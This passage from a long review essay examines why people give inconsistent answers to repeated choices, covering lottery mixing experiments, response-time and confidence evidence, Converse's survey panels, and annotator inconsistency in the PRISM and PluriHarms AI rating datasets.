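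Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their ranges could arise because people like the mixture itself, cannot rank the options, have only an imprecise idea of the lottery's value, or want to avoid regret. Two of their results are difficult to reconcile with the cautious model described earlier, in which people hedge between several ways of valuing money. In that model, nobody strictly prefers a mixture of a lottery and a sure amount to both of them, yet most participants seemed to do so. The model also implies that people who mix are more prone to favor certainty. In the first experiment, people who varied their announced answers showed slightly more of this bias (correlation 0.22), but in the later one, people with less of the bias mixed more.

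People also mix when one option is clearly better. According to Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, Rehbeck and Stelnicki let participants mix two sums of money, and more than 70% of the resulting mixtures gave some probability to the smaller sum. A taste for hedging cannot explain this, since the smaller sum can only make the person worse off. At least some people who choose a mixture have therefore misunderstood the task or are using the scale for something else. The format probably matters here too, since only one of the 103 participants in Zurich chose a mixed urn for the dominated pair.

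The same doubt applies to evidence that mixing is a stable trait. When Agranov, Healy and Nielsen repeated questions consecutively in several kinds of games and individual choices, 17% of participants never mixed and 52% always did. Agranov and Ortoleva add that most of this mixing persisted after explicit training, which makes simple misunderstanding less likely. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that the study counted people as mixing if they gave their usual answer less than 90% of the time. Someone whose judgment is generally noisy would meet that standard in every domain without wanting to mix.

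Adeney devised a way to check whether people actually prefer the mixtures they choose. Suppose a participant sets a slider to give lottery A a 70% chance and lottery B a 30% chance. Later, the participant divides the odds between lottery A and that 70–30 mixture. If the mixture was their favorite option, they should give it a 100% chance. If the 70% only meant that they leaned toward A, they should lean toward A again, because they would prefer A to a mixture that includes some B. Participants could also skip a question and accept an undisclosed mixture, and Adeney treated skipping as a sign that they did not know what they preferred.

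In the version with a slider, participants skipped only about 9% of the initial questions. When they had chosen a mixture and also answered the later question, they put at least 90% of the weight on their own mixture 15% of the time, compared with the 18% expected from random slider settings. But 76% of these answers were consistent with a steady lean toward one lottery.

The result for leaning is weaker than it looks, because random answers would have fitted the pattern 60–69% of the time, depending on the method of calculation. Those figures imply that an initial 50–50 split counts as a fit whatever the person does next. Without the even splits, roughly 65% of answers leaned in a consistent direction, compared with 55% expected by chance. The evidence against a preference for mixtures is much stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative.

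Adeney interprets the leaning as stochastic choice, meaning a definite preference combined with noise. That description suits answers given at different times, but it is odd for a slider, which a person sets once, on purpose. In another version, participants answered the same question ten times on one screen, and the overall pattern was similar. Someone who fills in seven As and three Bs in a row can hardly have misjudged the lotteries three times. They probably switched deliberately, to express a lean toward A or out of a habit of diversifying, rather than because they preferred the resulting mixture to A.

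### Hidden repeats in surveys

Intended switching is clearest when people can see all the repetitions, as when they give ten answers on one screen or know that a question will come up three times in a row. Something similar happens outside the laboratory when applicants to German medical schools submit several rankings of universities at the same time, only one of which will count for a given place. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that 14% of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even though they had a lot at stake and could see what they had written in the other rankings.

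Surveys like the kidney studies are very different, because the researchers disguise the repeats and spread them over several days. Participants may still have recognized some repeats, as nearly everyone did in the lottery experiment that showed seven pairs eight times each. But most people who noticed the repeats in that experiment tried to give the same answer. If survey participants do the same, recognition should make their answers more stable. Deliberate randomization is therefore an unlikely explanation for most switching in surveys, especially given the poor match between people's hidden answers and the urns they chose.

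Moral choices might be an exception, because they give people a reason to randomize that lottery choices do not. A participant who thinks two patients have equally strong claims might want each to have a chance. In an experiment by Kircher and colleagues, about a third of participants dividing money with another person let a lottery pick the division when they had that option. But a wish to be fair does not by itself produce inconsistent answers to a survey question. A participant who believes they are deciding only once has to pick one patient, and could give both a chance only by choosing at random in their head.

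Researchers could test this by adapting the urns to kidney patients. After the hidden repeats, participants would choose the odds of a draw between the two patients, and the researchers would compare those odds with how often each participant had picked each patient. A close match would suggest that participants had been trying to divide the chances between the patients. If most participants with inconsistent answers refused the draw and named one patient, that would suggest they had wanted to give a single answer all along.

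## Response times, confidence and added thinking time

Keswani and colleagues used response time to measure deliberation, and of their three measures it had the weakest link to instability. Even a strong link would support their interpretation only if slow answers indicated careful thought. Economists and psychologists have argued about that assumption for years, mostly in research on whether people are generous by instinct.

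### What a slow answer shows

In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak studied public-goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a pool that benefits everyone. People who answered quickly contributed more, which the researchers took to mean that cooperation is intuitive and selfishness takes thought. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) objects that people answer quickly whenever they have a strong preference. Whichever answer an experiment makes more attractive will therefore tend to be the faster one.

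They tested this by varying the value of a contribution. In groups of four, 175 students in Zurich each decided how many of their 40 units to contribute. Each contributed unit paid every member 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units. At the highest rate, contributing a unit left the contributor only 0.1 units worse off and gave the other three members 2.7 units in total.

| Payment to each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half of participants | Slower half of participants |
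|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (as in the 2012 study) | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half contributed more than the slower half only when contributing was cheap. At the lowest rate they contributed much less, and at the middle rate the difference was not statistically significant. If cooperation were simply the quicker response, the faster half should have contributed more at every rate.

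Krajbich and colleagues found the same thing when 25 people made 70 choices between two ways of dividing money with someone else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but participants also chose selfishly 64% of the time. The researchers then estimated how much each participant cared about the other person's money and compared choices with equally large gaps in value. They found no difference in speed between selfish and generous choices.

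They could even create a difference in response times by leaving out data. When 41 people chose between $25 immediately and a larger sum later, they took about as long to choose either option. The researchers then kept only the 140 of 216 questions on which the immediate payment was relatively attractive. On those questions, people chose the immediate payment about a tenth of a second faster than they chose to wait. The people and their answers were the same, so the new difference can't be evidence of how they think.

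In both sets of choices, people took longer to give the kind of answer they gave less often, whether that was generous or selfish. We would expect this if people depart from their usual kind of answer mainly when the options seem about equally good to them, even if nobody overrules a first impulse.

These results don't prove that people have only one way of deciding. A sample of 25 could easily miss a small difference in speed, and Krajbich and colleagues say their argument does not cover experiments with time pressure. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in a commentary on *Rethinking fast and slow*, describe deliberate thinking as thinking that uses working memory and can override an automatic response. Speed is not part of that definition, so people may have deliberated even if their speed is a poor guide to whether they did.

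Rand himself later moved toward a similar view. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) argue that conflict between the options determines how long people take to respond. People who contributed a moderate amount took longer than those who contributed very little or a lot. A slow answer is direct evidence only that the person found the choice close, though someone who feels torn may well be reconsidering the reasons for each option.

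One difficulty with all these studies is that the researchers infer closeness from choices. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let people report it. He showed 138 participants 50 menus of gift cards and let them select more than one card. Anyone who selected everything on a menu could receive a random item from it, so selecting everything made sense only when all the options seemed equally good. On menus with two options, participants selected both 16% of the time. They took 7.6 seconds on average to select both, compared with 5.8 seconds to select one.

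This fits the idea that people are slow when they are indifferent, although Gerasimou points out that ticking two boxes also takes longer than ticking one. His results also suggest that indifference is common. A consistent ranking described the choices of 100 participants fairly well, and 83% of those rankings included at least one tie. A survey that forces people to pick one option would turn these ties into arbitrary answers, which could easily change the next time.

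### Using response times to recover preferences

Response times can still help reveal what someone prefers. In a random utility model, someone who chooses x over y more than half the time doesn't necessarily value x more, even if the errors average out to zero. That conclusion requires further assumptions about the errors.

Suppose the holidaymaker finds the sea better by 1 on 60% of occasions and the mountains better by 3 on the other 40%. She chooses the sea more often, but its average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so on average she favors the mountains. Someone who sees only her choices cannot rule out this possibility. As Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) explain in *Time Will Tell*, an analyst can infer nothing about preferences from choices alone without assuming something about the distribution of errors.

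Their solution relies on people answering faster when the gap they perceive at that moment is larger. If this is true of the holidaymaker, she will be quick on the days she chooses the mountains, and her speed will give away how strongly she feels. More generally, let p be the probability that a person chooses x, and let Fx(t) and Fy(t) be the proportions of their x and y answers that take no longer than t. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that the person values x at least as much as y if

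Fy(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · Fx(t) for every time t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p simplifies the condition. For any deadline, the person must have answered x within it at least as often as y. The holidaymaker fails this test because, with a short enough deadline, only her quick answers count, and those are all for the mountains.

The proof is short. Quick answers come from large gaps, so the condition implies that, for any size m, the gap favors x by more than m at least as often as it favors y by more than m. The average gap is the integral over all m of

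P(gap > m) − P(gap < −m),

and since this difference is never negative, neither is the average.

If someone's less common answer is also the slower one, the condition holds, and the more common answer is the one they value more on average. This is true even though slow minority answers might seem to show that people sometimes reconsider a first impression. For example, if a person picks patient A eight times out of ten and takes longer over the other two choices, the timing is a reason to trust the eight choices of A.

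If the errors are symmetric, response times can also rank options that the person has never compared. Suppose someone chooses the sea over the mountains 80% of the time, and the sea over a city break 80% of the time. The frequencies alone don't show whether this person prefers the mountains or the city. Let v be the average gap in favor of the sea in one of these pairs. Since the errors are symmetric, the gap exceeds 2v as often as it falls below zero, which is 20% of the time. Larger gaps produce faster answers, so these occasions are the fastest quarter of the answers in favor of the sea. The time that separates them from the rest is how long the person takes when the gap is exactly 2v. If that time is four seconds when the alternative is the mountains and three when it is the city, the average gap is smaller for the mountains, so the person prefers the mountains to the city.

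This method would be hard to apply to the existing kidney surveys because it needs each person's full distribution of response times for one question, and participants saw each repeated comparison at most 20 times. Response times also include the time people take to read about the patients. The method can tolerate some unrelated variation in speed, but it fails if that variation reverses the link between large gaps and fast answers.

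The method also cannot explain why a person's answers vary, because random utility can represent either misperception or changing tastes. If the holidaymaker misjudges the options, her average gap is her real preference and the rest is error. If her tastes change with the weather, the average combines several preferences, each sincere at the time.

A clear failure of the condition would be more informative, because standard diffusion models and random utility models with symmetric errors always satisfy it. For example, someone's unusual answers might be so quick that they outnumber the usual ones among answers given within two seconds. These models could not explain that pattern, but hasty misclicks could.

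### Asking people how sure they are

Researchers can also ask people directly how difficult they found a question. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked 500 people to name the sure amount they considered just as good as each of various lotteries. A typical lottery paid about $20 with some probability and otherwise nothing. Someone who answered $8 then stated how certain they were that the lottery was really worth between $7.50 and $8.50 to them. Cognitive uncertainty is the remaining probability, so someone who is 70% certain has a cognitive uncertainty of 30%.

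Participants reported some uncertainty about 83% of their valuations. When they valued the same lottery twice, their two reports of uncertainty were strongly correlated (0.70), so they were not just picking numbers arbitrarily. The more uncertain they were, the further apart their two valuations of the same lottery tended to be (rank correlation 0.27). In a separate experiment, in which another 500 people estimated probabilities from evidence, the corresponding correlation was 0.30.

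These correlations are modest, but the difference between two answers is a very rough measure of how much someone's answers vary, because a person with large errors will sometimes give two similar answers by luck. If the standard deviation of people's error sizes were half the mean, even a perfect measure of error size would correlate at only about 0.5 with the difference between two answers. People therefore seem to have a fair idea of when their answers are unreliable.

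That awareness is evidence that slips are not the main cause, since people who misclicked without noticing would have no reason to feel unsure. People who deliberately varied their answers should also feel sure. But cognitive uncertainty is consistent with both strength-dependent noise and constructed preferences. Enke and Graeber designed the question to cover every source of doubt, including trouble with arithmetic, poor memory and not knowing one's own tastes, and they warn that it cannot distinguish between them.

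Total time spent on the study was largely unrelated to how uncertain people felt. This comparison is between people, so each person may still have taken longer on the questions they felt unsure about. But the result suggests that researchers should not treat slowness and self-reported uncertainty as interchangeable.

Feeling unsure is also different from thinking that one has made a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this with more than 4,000 people. It calls a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but a perfect ability to work out the best option, would choose differently. Participants often expressed low confidence in choices they did not think were improvable. Some were worried about how the lottery would turn out, some were nearly indifferent, and others were unsure what standard to judge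 the options by.

Each of these has a different implication for repeated answers. Someone who worries about losing a gamble may still be certain they want to take it, and would choose it again. Someone who is nearly indifferent will switch easily but lose little by doing so. People who are unsure what standard to apply are most like the doctor torn between equity and efficiency, and are probably the most likely to construct a preference as they answer.

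Bernheim and colleagues also found that confidence can lead to a different conclusion than other evidence of error. In the common ratio effect, people change which of two lotteries they prefer when the chances of winning are scaled down by the same factor. People often behave similarly in tasks that involve no risk, where it is plainly a mistake, which suggests that the effect is a mistake too. But participants' confidence suggested that those who did *not* show the effect were making mistakes. They traced much of the behavior in the riskless tasks to participants who wrongly thought those tasks involved some risk. They conclude that neither method is reliable enough to identify choices that people would want corrected.

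### Reported difficulty and computed difficulty

Keswani and colleagues did not ask participants how hard each comparison was. They computed difficulty from the gap between the options' fitted scores, but a person can find a comparison harder or easier than that gap would suggest.

| | Person feels sure | Person feels unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Large fitted gap** | Has a clear preference | Wants more information, or doubts the rule they usually follow |
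| **Small fitted gap** | Thinks the patients have equal claims, or follows a rule the model misses | Feels torn between the patients |

For example, a participant who considers only whether a patient has children might decide instantly and without doubt, but if the fitted model spreads weight over several features, it could still classify the comparison as close. Another participant might always favor the patient who would gain more years of life, but feel uneasy when the other patient has waited much longer. The model would classify that comparison as easy, even though the participant may think about it most.

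Computed difficulty is partly bound to correlate with instability because it is calculated from the choices themselves, as with the Bradley-Terry model. Reported difficulty is separate information, so it could have turned out to be unrelated to inconsistency. Enke and Graeber's correlations are smaller than the 0.43 that Boerstler and colleagues found between score gaps and stability, but they are not a automatic result of how difficulty was measured.

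Even in theory, more confident and consistent choices are not necessarily better ones. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) analyze a person who gets imperfect information about two options and then picks the one that seems better. They compare how randomly the person chooses, how confident the person is that the choice was correct, and how well the person does on average. They prove that how two situations rank on any two of these measures does not determine how they rank on the third.

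A man decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. Leaving it at home is 1 point better than taking it on dry days and 5 points worse on wet days. It rains one day in ten. If he never looks outside, his best choice is to leave it at home every day. He is then perfectly consistent and 90% confident of being right each time, and he gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points a day compared with always taking it.

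Now suppose he looks at the clouds, which are dark on every wet day and on a third of dry days, and takes the umbrella whenever they are dark. His choices on dry days become inconsistent, and his average confidence drops to 70% because he knows that most dark mornings stay dry. But he never gets wet, and his gain rises to 0.6 points a day.

Chambers and colleagues also identify conditions under which the measures agree. All three agree if better information makes the person more likely to choose the better option, whichever that is. Looking at the clouds doesn't meet this condition, because it makes the man less likely to leave the umbrella at home on dry days. Confidence and average performance, though not consistency, also agree if the person's gain depends only on being right and not on how much better the right option is, as in a typical test of perception. Moral choices aren't like that,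 since giving the kidney to the wrong patient is a much worse mistake when the patients' claims are very unequal. Like the man who looks at the clouds, a participant who switches more after paying closer attention to the patients is not necessarily deciding worse.

### Making questions harder

Experiments that alter the task are better evidence of what causes people to change their answers than correlations with speed or confidence, which can't show causation. Enke and Graeber made some lotteries harder to evaluate by writing the probability as a calculation, such as (7 × 6 / 2 − 11)% instead of 10%. The lottery was the same, so people with a given taste for risk had no reason to value it differently.

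Participants reported more uncertainty about the harder lotteries, and their valuations were less sensitive to the probability of winning than when the numbers were simple. The same happened when a random draw determined the probability itself. Uncertain people showed this insensitivity with ordinary lotteries too. A one-point increase in the chance of winning raised the valuation by about 0.73% of the prize with no cognitive uncertainty, but by only about 0.40% with 50% uncertainty.

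This is good causal evidence that difficulty processing a question affects people's answers. But the main effect is a bias, not just more variation. Enke and Graeber suggest that when people have only a vague idea of what a lottery is worth, they stay closer to an intermediate value they would give without thinking. Repeating the question does not average out errors of this kind.

In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, Witzig (2024) found a similar bias in choices that affect other people. In his experiment, 300 participants repeatedly chose between taking one amount of money and giving another amount to someone else. One group saw each amount as a sum they had to add up. That group responded less to changes in the amounts and chose to give significantly more often.

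Witzig also showed participants the same pairs of numbers and asked only which was larger. The group doing arithmetic again responded less to the numbers, and less often picked the one that had earlier been the payment to themselves. This task had nothing to do with generosity, so the arithmetic most likely made people misjudge the numbers in a consistent direction, rather than making them kinder, perhaps by leaving them less time to be selfish.

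In Witzig's model, a person takes the money if the ratio of their own payment to the other person's is above a personal threshold. Suppose a woman values another person's euro a quarter as much as her own, so her threshold is 0.25. Offered €3 for herself or €10 for someone else, she sees a ratio of 0.30 and takes the €3. If the amounts are shown as arithmetic sums, she may have only a rough impression of them. Suppose she expects ratios to be around 0.20 and settles halfway between that and the true ratio on a logarithmic scale. She will then judge the ratio to be about 0.245 and let the other person have the €10, even though her values haven't changed.

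This weakens one of the tests for constructed preferences. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a person's more common answer should stay the same when the question is presented differently. Witzig's results suggest that errors can favor one side and so reverse the more common answer without any change in values. To show that people constructed a new preference, a researcher would need to rule out this kind of misjudgment, for instance with a matching task like the number comparison.

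Witzig also found that confidence and response times were more closely related to behavior when participants compared numbers than when they made altruistic choices. Both measures may be better guides to performance on questions with a correct answer than to the quality of a moral judgment.

### Making people think longer, or think again

If people give inconsistent answers because they have not thought enough, more time to think should make them more consistent. Both the simple diffusion model and the account of sampled considerations predict this effect.

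Nordgren and Dijksterhuis reported the opposite result in 2009, finding that people became less consistent when they deliberated more. This is closer to the evidence Keswani and colleagues need than a correlation with response time is, because it concerns the effect of thinking more rather than which answers are slow. It is hard to reconcile with either of the simple models.

One possible explanation is that thinking changes what people base their answers on. Suppose the holidaymaker's immediate reaction is nearly always to prefer the sea. If someone tells her to think carefully, she may set that reaction aside and look for a reason. If 40% of the reasons that come to mind favor the mountains and she goes with the first, she will choose the mountains 40% of the time. This would support the view that people construct preferences as they deliberate. But the extra steps could also introduce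 errors, as adding up sums did in Witzig's experiment. The finding therefore suggests that deliberation can make answers less stable, but it does not show that the resulting changes of mind are reasonable.

People who are told to deliberate may also think differently from those who deliberate unprompted. Someone who must justify preferring one painting to another may have to invent reasons, but someone choosing between two kidney patients probably expects to have reasons anyway, so an instruction to think might change much less.

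Rand, Greene and Nowak also tested time pressure, and people cooperated most when they had to hurry. In the diffusion model, however, hurrying lowers the threshold, which moves the probability of every choice closer to 50%. If someone gives the generous answer 12% of the time without pressure, halving the threshold raises this to 27%, although the person has become no more generous. Witzig cites work by Hutcherson and colleagues that makes a similar argument about differences between people. In the simple diffusion model, hurrying can make a minority answer more common but can't make it the majority answer, so only a shift past 50% would suggest that people in a hurry favor something different.

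Valuation surveys, which ask what people would pay for things like cleaner water, can add thinking time more naturally by letting respondents take the question home overnight. But respondents might use the time to check their budget or ask their family, and so return with new information as well as more thought. A change in the average answer would not show whether they had become more consistent. To test that, researchers would have to question both the delayed group and an undelayed group twice, then compare how often each group's answers conflicted.

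Letting people revise inconsistent choices tests more directly whether they regard the inconsistency as an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which general principles they wanted their lottery choices to follow, then let them reconsider choices that broke those principles. Many people revised their choices to fit. This suggests that their original choices were mistakes by their own standards, as a noise account would predict but deliberate randomization would not.

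However, the comparison was between a choice and a principle, not two answers to the same question, and a person could break a principle in exactly the same way every time. People may also have revised their choices to look consistent after the experimenter drew attention to the conflict. The revisions are most convincing when people could just as easily have dropped the principle and kept the choice, because the direction of the change then shows which one they were more committed to.

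In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that participants who worried about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient about money. These participants did not hold their first answer firmly, perhaps because they thought it was wrong, or perhaps because they were close to indifferent and had little reason to resist the advice.

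### Whether choosing changes later preferences

Asking a question could affect the answer to the next one. Some psychologists think people partly infer their tastes from their own behavior. For example, a shopper who is unsure whether she likes a shampoo remembers buying it before, assumes she had a good reason, and buys it again. If this happened in surveys, a person's first arbitrary choice could become a preference, and later answers would be more consistent without better reflecting what the person valued at the start.

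Many experiments seem to show that people like an object more after choosing it, but *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) points out that the traditional design can produce this result even when preferences are stable. In that design, participants rate several objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them again. Suppose a man would rate one poster 6.3 and another 5.8 on average, but happens to give both a 6. He will probably choose the first poster, because he likes it slightly more. When he rates them again, the scores will on average return to 6.3 and 5.8, so it will look as though choosing the poster made him like it more.

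Later experiments avoided this by tricking participants about what they had chosen. Alós-Ferrer and Granic controlled people's choices without deceiving them. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and showed everyone eight target lotteries, each paired with a plainly better lottery in one group and a plainly worse one in the other. People who wanted more money would reject all eight targets in the first group and choose all eight in the second, whatever their attitude to risk. Participants then chose between each target lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse.

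The researchers excluded anyone who had chosen a plainly worse lottery, which left 586 people. Those who had earlier chosen the target lotteries later picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had earlier rejected them. The difference is about 0.4 percentage points per choice, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so an effect of more than about four points is unlikely. There was also little difference on the four pairs designed to be hard, where a small influence should have mattered most.

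This is strong evidence that choosing a lottery does not make people prefer it a few minutes later. It does not support preference change as an explanation for instability within a session, and it suggests that researchers can ask people to choose repeatedly without creating the preferences they are trying to measure.

The result may not extend to moral choices. The first-stage choices were so easy that participants had nothing to resolve, whereas someone deciding between two kidney patients has to give up one good thing for another. Psychologists have long argued that such choices are uncomfortable, and that people reduce the discomfort by coming to value the chosen option more. Alós-Ferrer and Granic did not test this, and they say nobody has yet found a good way to do so for economic choices. Participants in the kidney surveys whose rules became simpler over time might have been partly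 learning what they thought by making the choices.

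## Answers given without a settled opinion, in surveys and AI rating data

Someone choosing between two kidney patients or two lotteries has something concrete to compare. Pollsters often ask about matters that people have never considered, and AI developers ask annotators to score chatbot replies that give them little to judge. People who answer such a question inconsistently may not have even a weak preference. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to tell whether they do.

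### Missing opinions or poor questions

Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), analyzed a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing. Converse estimated from congressional votes that politicians would take the same side 18 times in 20. People's party loyalty was far more stable than their policy opinions.

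People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third, four years later, just as well as their answers in the second did. If everyone had the same chance of a lasting change of mind every two years, agreement between a person's answers should have fallen from 65% after two years to about 55% after four. Converse could find only two simple explanations. One was that some people deliberately switched sides at every interview, which he dismissed as nonsensical. The other was his "black and white" model, in which some people never change their minds and everyone else answers as if tossing a coin.

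Converse tested the model on a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electrical power. He expected that most people had never thought about this, and that little had happened in those years to change the minds of the rest. The model fitted the answers almost perfectly. It fitted other questions less well, which he put down to a small group whose opinions had really changed. If 13 in 20 people gave the same answer both times to an evenly divided question, the model would imply that only 30% had an opinion, because the other 70% would match their earlier answer half the time by chance.

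In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen reanalyzed the panel and blamed the inconsistent answers on the questions instead. In his model everyone has a stable attitude, but vague wording leads people to report it imperfectly. Once he corrected for this error, attitudes seemed much more stable. He also found that educated and politically interested people, who should be more likely to have opinions, answered hardly more reliably than others.

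Converse had considered whether the questions were bad. He found that people who had brought up an issue themselves earlier in the interview gave much more stable answers about it, so the same question worked well for some people and badly for others. The two findings are compatible, since someone can follow politics closely without caring about public housing. But people who bring up an issue unprompted probably also have stronger opinions about it, so their answers would also be more stable if noise decreases as opinions get stronger.

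John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a different explanation in 1992, that people answer from whichever considerations come to mind. In interviews that asked people what they were thinking about as they answered, many mentioned considerations on both sides, and those who did were more likely to change their answers later. Such people have thoughts about the issue, so they are not answering at random, but they have no single attitude that a better question could measure. The idea owes a lot to Converse. According to Washington Monthly's *Remembering Philip Converse* (2015), Zaller described his own book on public opinion as "essentially a synthesis and extension" of two of Converse's early papers.

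### How many interviews it takes

Suppose opinion on a yes/no question is evenly divided, and 40% of people hold a fixed view while the rest toss a coin each time they are asked. In any two interviews, 70% of people will give the same answer both times, and the correlation between the first and second answers will be 0.40, whether the interviews are a week or ten years apart.

Now suppose everyone holds a fixed view but reports it correctly only 81.6% of the time. Two answers match when both reports are correct or both are incorrect, which happens 0.816² + 0.184² = 70% of the time. The correlation is again 0.40 at every interval.

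A third interview doesn't help distinguish the two cases. With three yes/no answers, either all three pairs match or exactly one does, so the rate at which pairs match determines how many people give the same answer every time. That share is 55% in both cases, and the other patterns are also equally common in both. On an evenly divided question, the excellent fit of Converse's model over three interviews would therefore be no evidence against Achen's. The two models can make different predictions for three interviews only if opinion is lopsided.

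Four interviews can distinguish them even when opinion is evenly divided. The last column of the table adds a simple version of Zaller and Feldman's account. For 20% of people, all of a person's considerations favor one side. For the other 80%, three quarters of each person's considerations favor one side, and the person answers according to the first consideration that comes to mind. This version also produces a correlation of 0.40.

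| Answers over four interviews | 40% fixed, 60% tossing a coin | Everyone fixed, 81.6% reported correctly | 20% one-sided, 80% leaning three to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 47.5% | 44.5% | 45.6% |
| Three of one, one of the other | 30.0% | 42.0% | 37.5% |
| Two of each | 22.5% | 13.5% | 16.9% |

The share of people who never change their answer differs by only three points between Converse's model and the model with equal errors, and a survey of 1,000 people could easily fail to detect that difference. The share whose answers split evenly between the two sides is a better test, because people who answer at random produce many more even splits.

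However, strength-dependent noise would produce the same numbers as the last column if 20% of people had strong opinions that they always reported correctly, and 80% had weaker opinions that they reported correctly three quarters of the time. Achen's model is similar. It places attitudes along a scale and adds an error to each answer, so people near the middle are the most likely to land on the wrong side. Researchers can use a long panel to test whether the unstable answers all come from coin-tossing, but they cannot use it to tell whether someone who leans one way is drawing on mixed considerations or misreporting a weak opinion. That requires other evidence, such as what people say they were thinking about.

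### Scores for chatbot replies

Ghafouri and colleagues extend this dispute to AI training data in a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They looked for inconsistent answers in two public datasets.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people held conversations with 21 language models and scored each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100.

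Neither dataset included a retest, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves. It comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other. In one of these four pairs, the first request asked how a school records students' grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about them. People rated the second request 23 points more harmful on average, as the researchers expected. But the count of inconsistencies includes any difference of 15 points or more, even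 in the expected direction. According to the results in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs came from people who had rated the more harmful request higher. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points.

The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs count. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 54.9% of pairs were inconsistent in a robustness check that applied the same similarity threshold to a wider pool of 43,933 pairs. They do not say what they added to the pool. The wider pool may include different replies to the same request, since PRISM participants scored up to four replies to each opening message. If so, many of the differences in score would just mean that people liked one reply better than another.

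### The 44 identical replies

The cleanest cases in PRISM are 44 in which the request, the reply and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues read through these and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference to report | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | The person judges by whichever considerations stand out | 14 | 33.1 |
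| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may not be settled yet | 1 | 22.0 |

These cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers drew them only from pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points and do not report how many identical replies received similar scores.

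It is also unclear how many of the 44 are retests. Ghafouri and colleagues say the scores come from different occasions. But after the opening exchange in each PRISM conversation, participants saw two replies at a time from the same model, and a simple message can easily produce the same reply twice. In one case, a participant thanked the model for its "very helpful advice" and scored two identical replies at 100 and 50. That message probably belonged to a single conversation, so both replies may have been on the screen together. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether the person's opinion changed over time.

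The slider itself may cause some of the differences. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring replies this way adds noise to each person's ratings. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

The division into categories is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues classified as non-attitudes all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, seven of the eight involving factual questions, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this pattern as a sign that the categories are meaningful, but they had assigned the categories partly by content, so much of the pattern results from how they sorted the cases. The scores hardly distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

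People may have settled opinions even about the greetings. Someone can be sure that "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is a perfectly good greeting without knowing whether "perfectly good" means 50 or 100, so their ratings can vary while their opinion stays the same. They would probably choose that greeting over an insult every time.

### The same request in different words

PluriHarms contains no identical requests, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at the three pairs they considered equivalent. When a rater rated the two requests in a pair very differently, they interpret this as a constructed preference, because the rater seems to respond to the wording.

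| Request | Average ratings of the two versions | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Changing the wording of the reactor requests changed the average rating by 15 points, but people were not necessarily wrong to rate the two versions differently. One was about increasing reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other was about maximizing power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater could reasonably think one is more dangerous.

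The two app requests had almost the same average rating, although more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points. Their changes must have gone in both directions and largely canceled out. The wording may have affected different people in opposite ways, or their ratings might have varied just as much with identical wording. If each rating included a random error with a standard deviation of about 17 points, two ratings of one request would differ by more than 30 points about 22% of the time. We can't tell which explanation is right because the requests people rated were not identical.

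Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded requests. Two people (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is too few to show much about the effect of wording.

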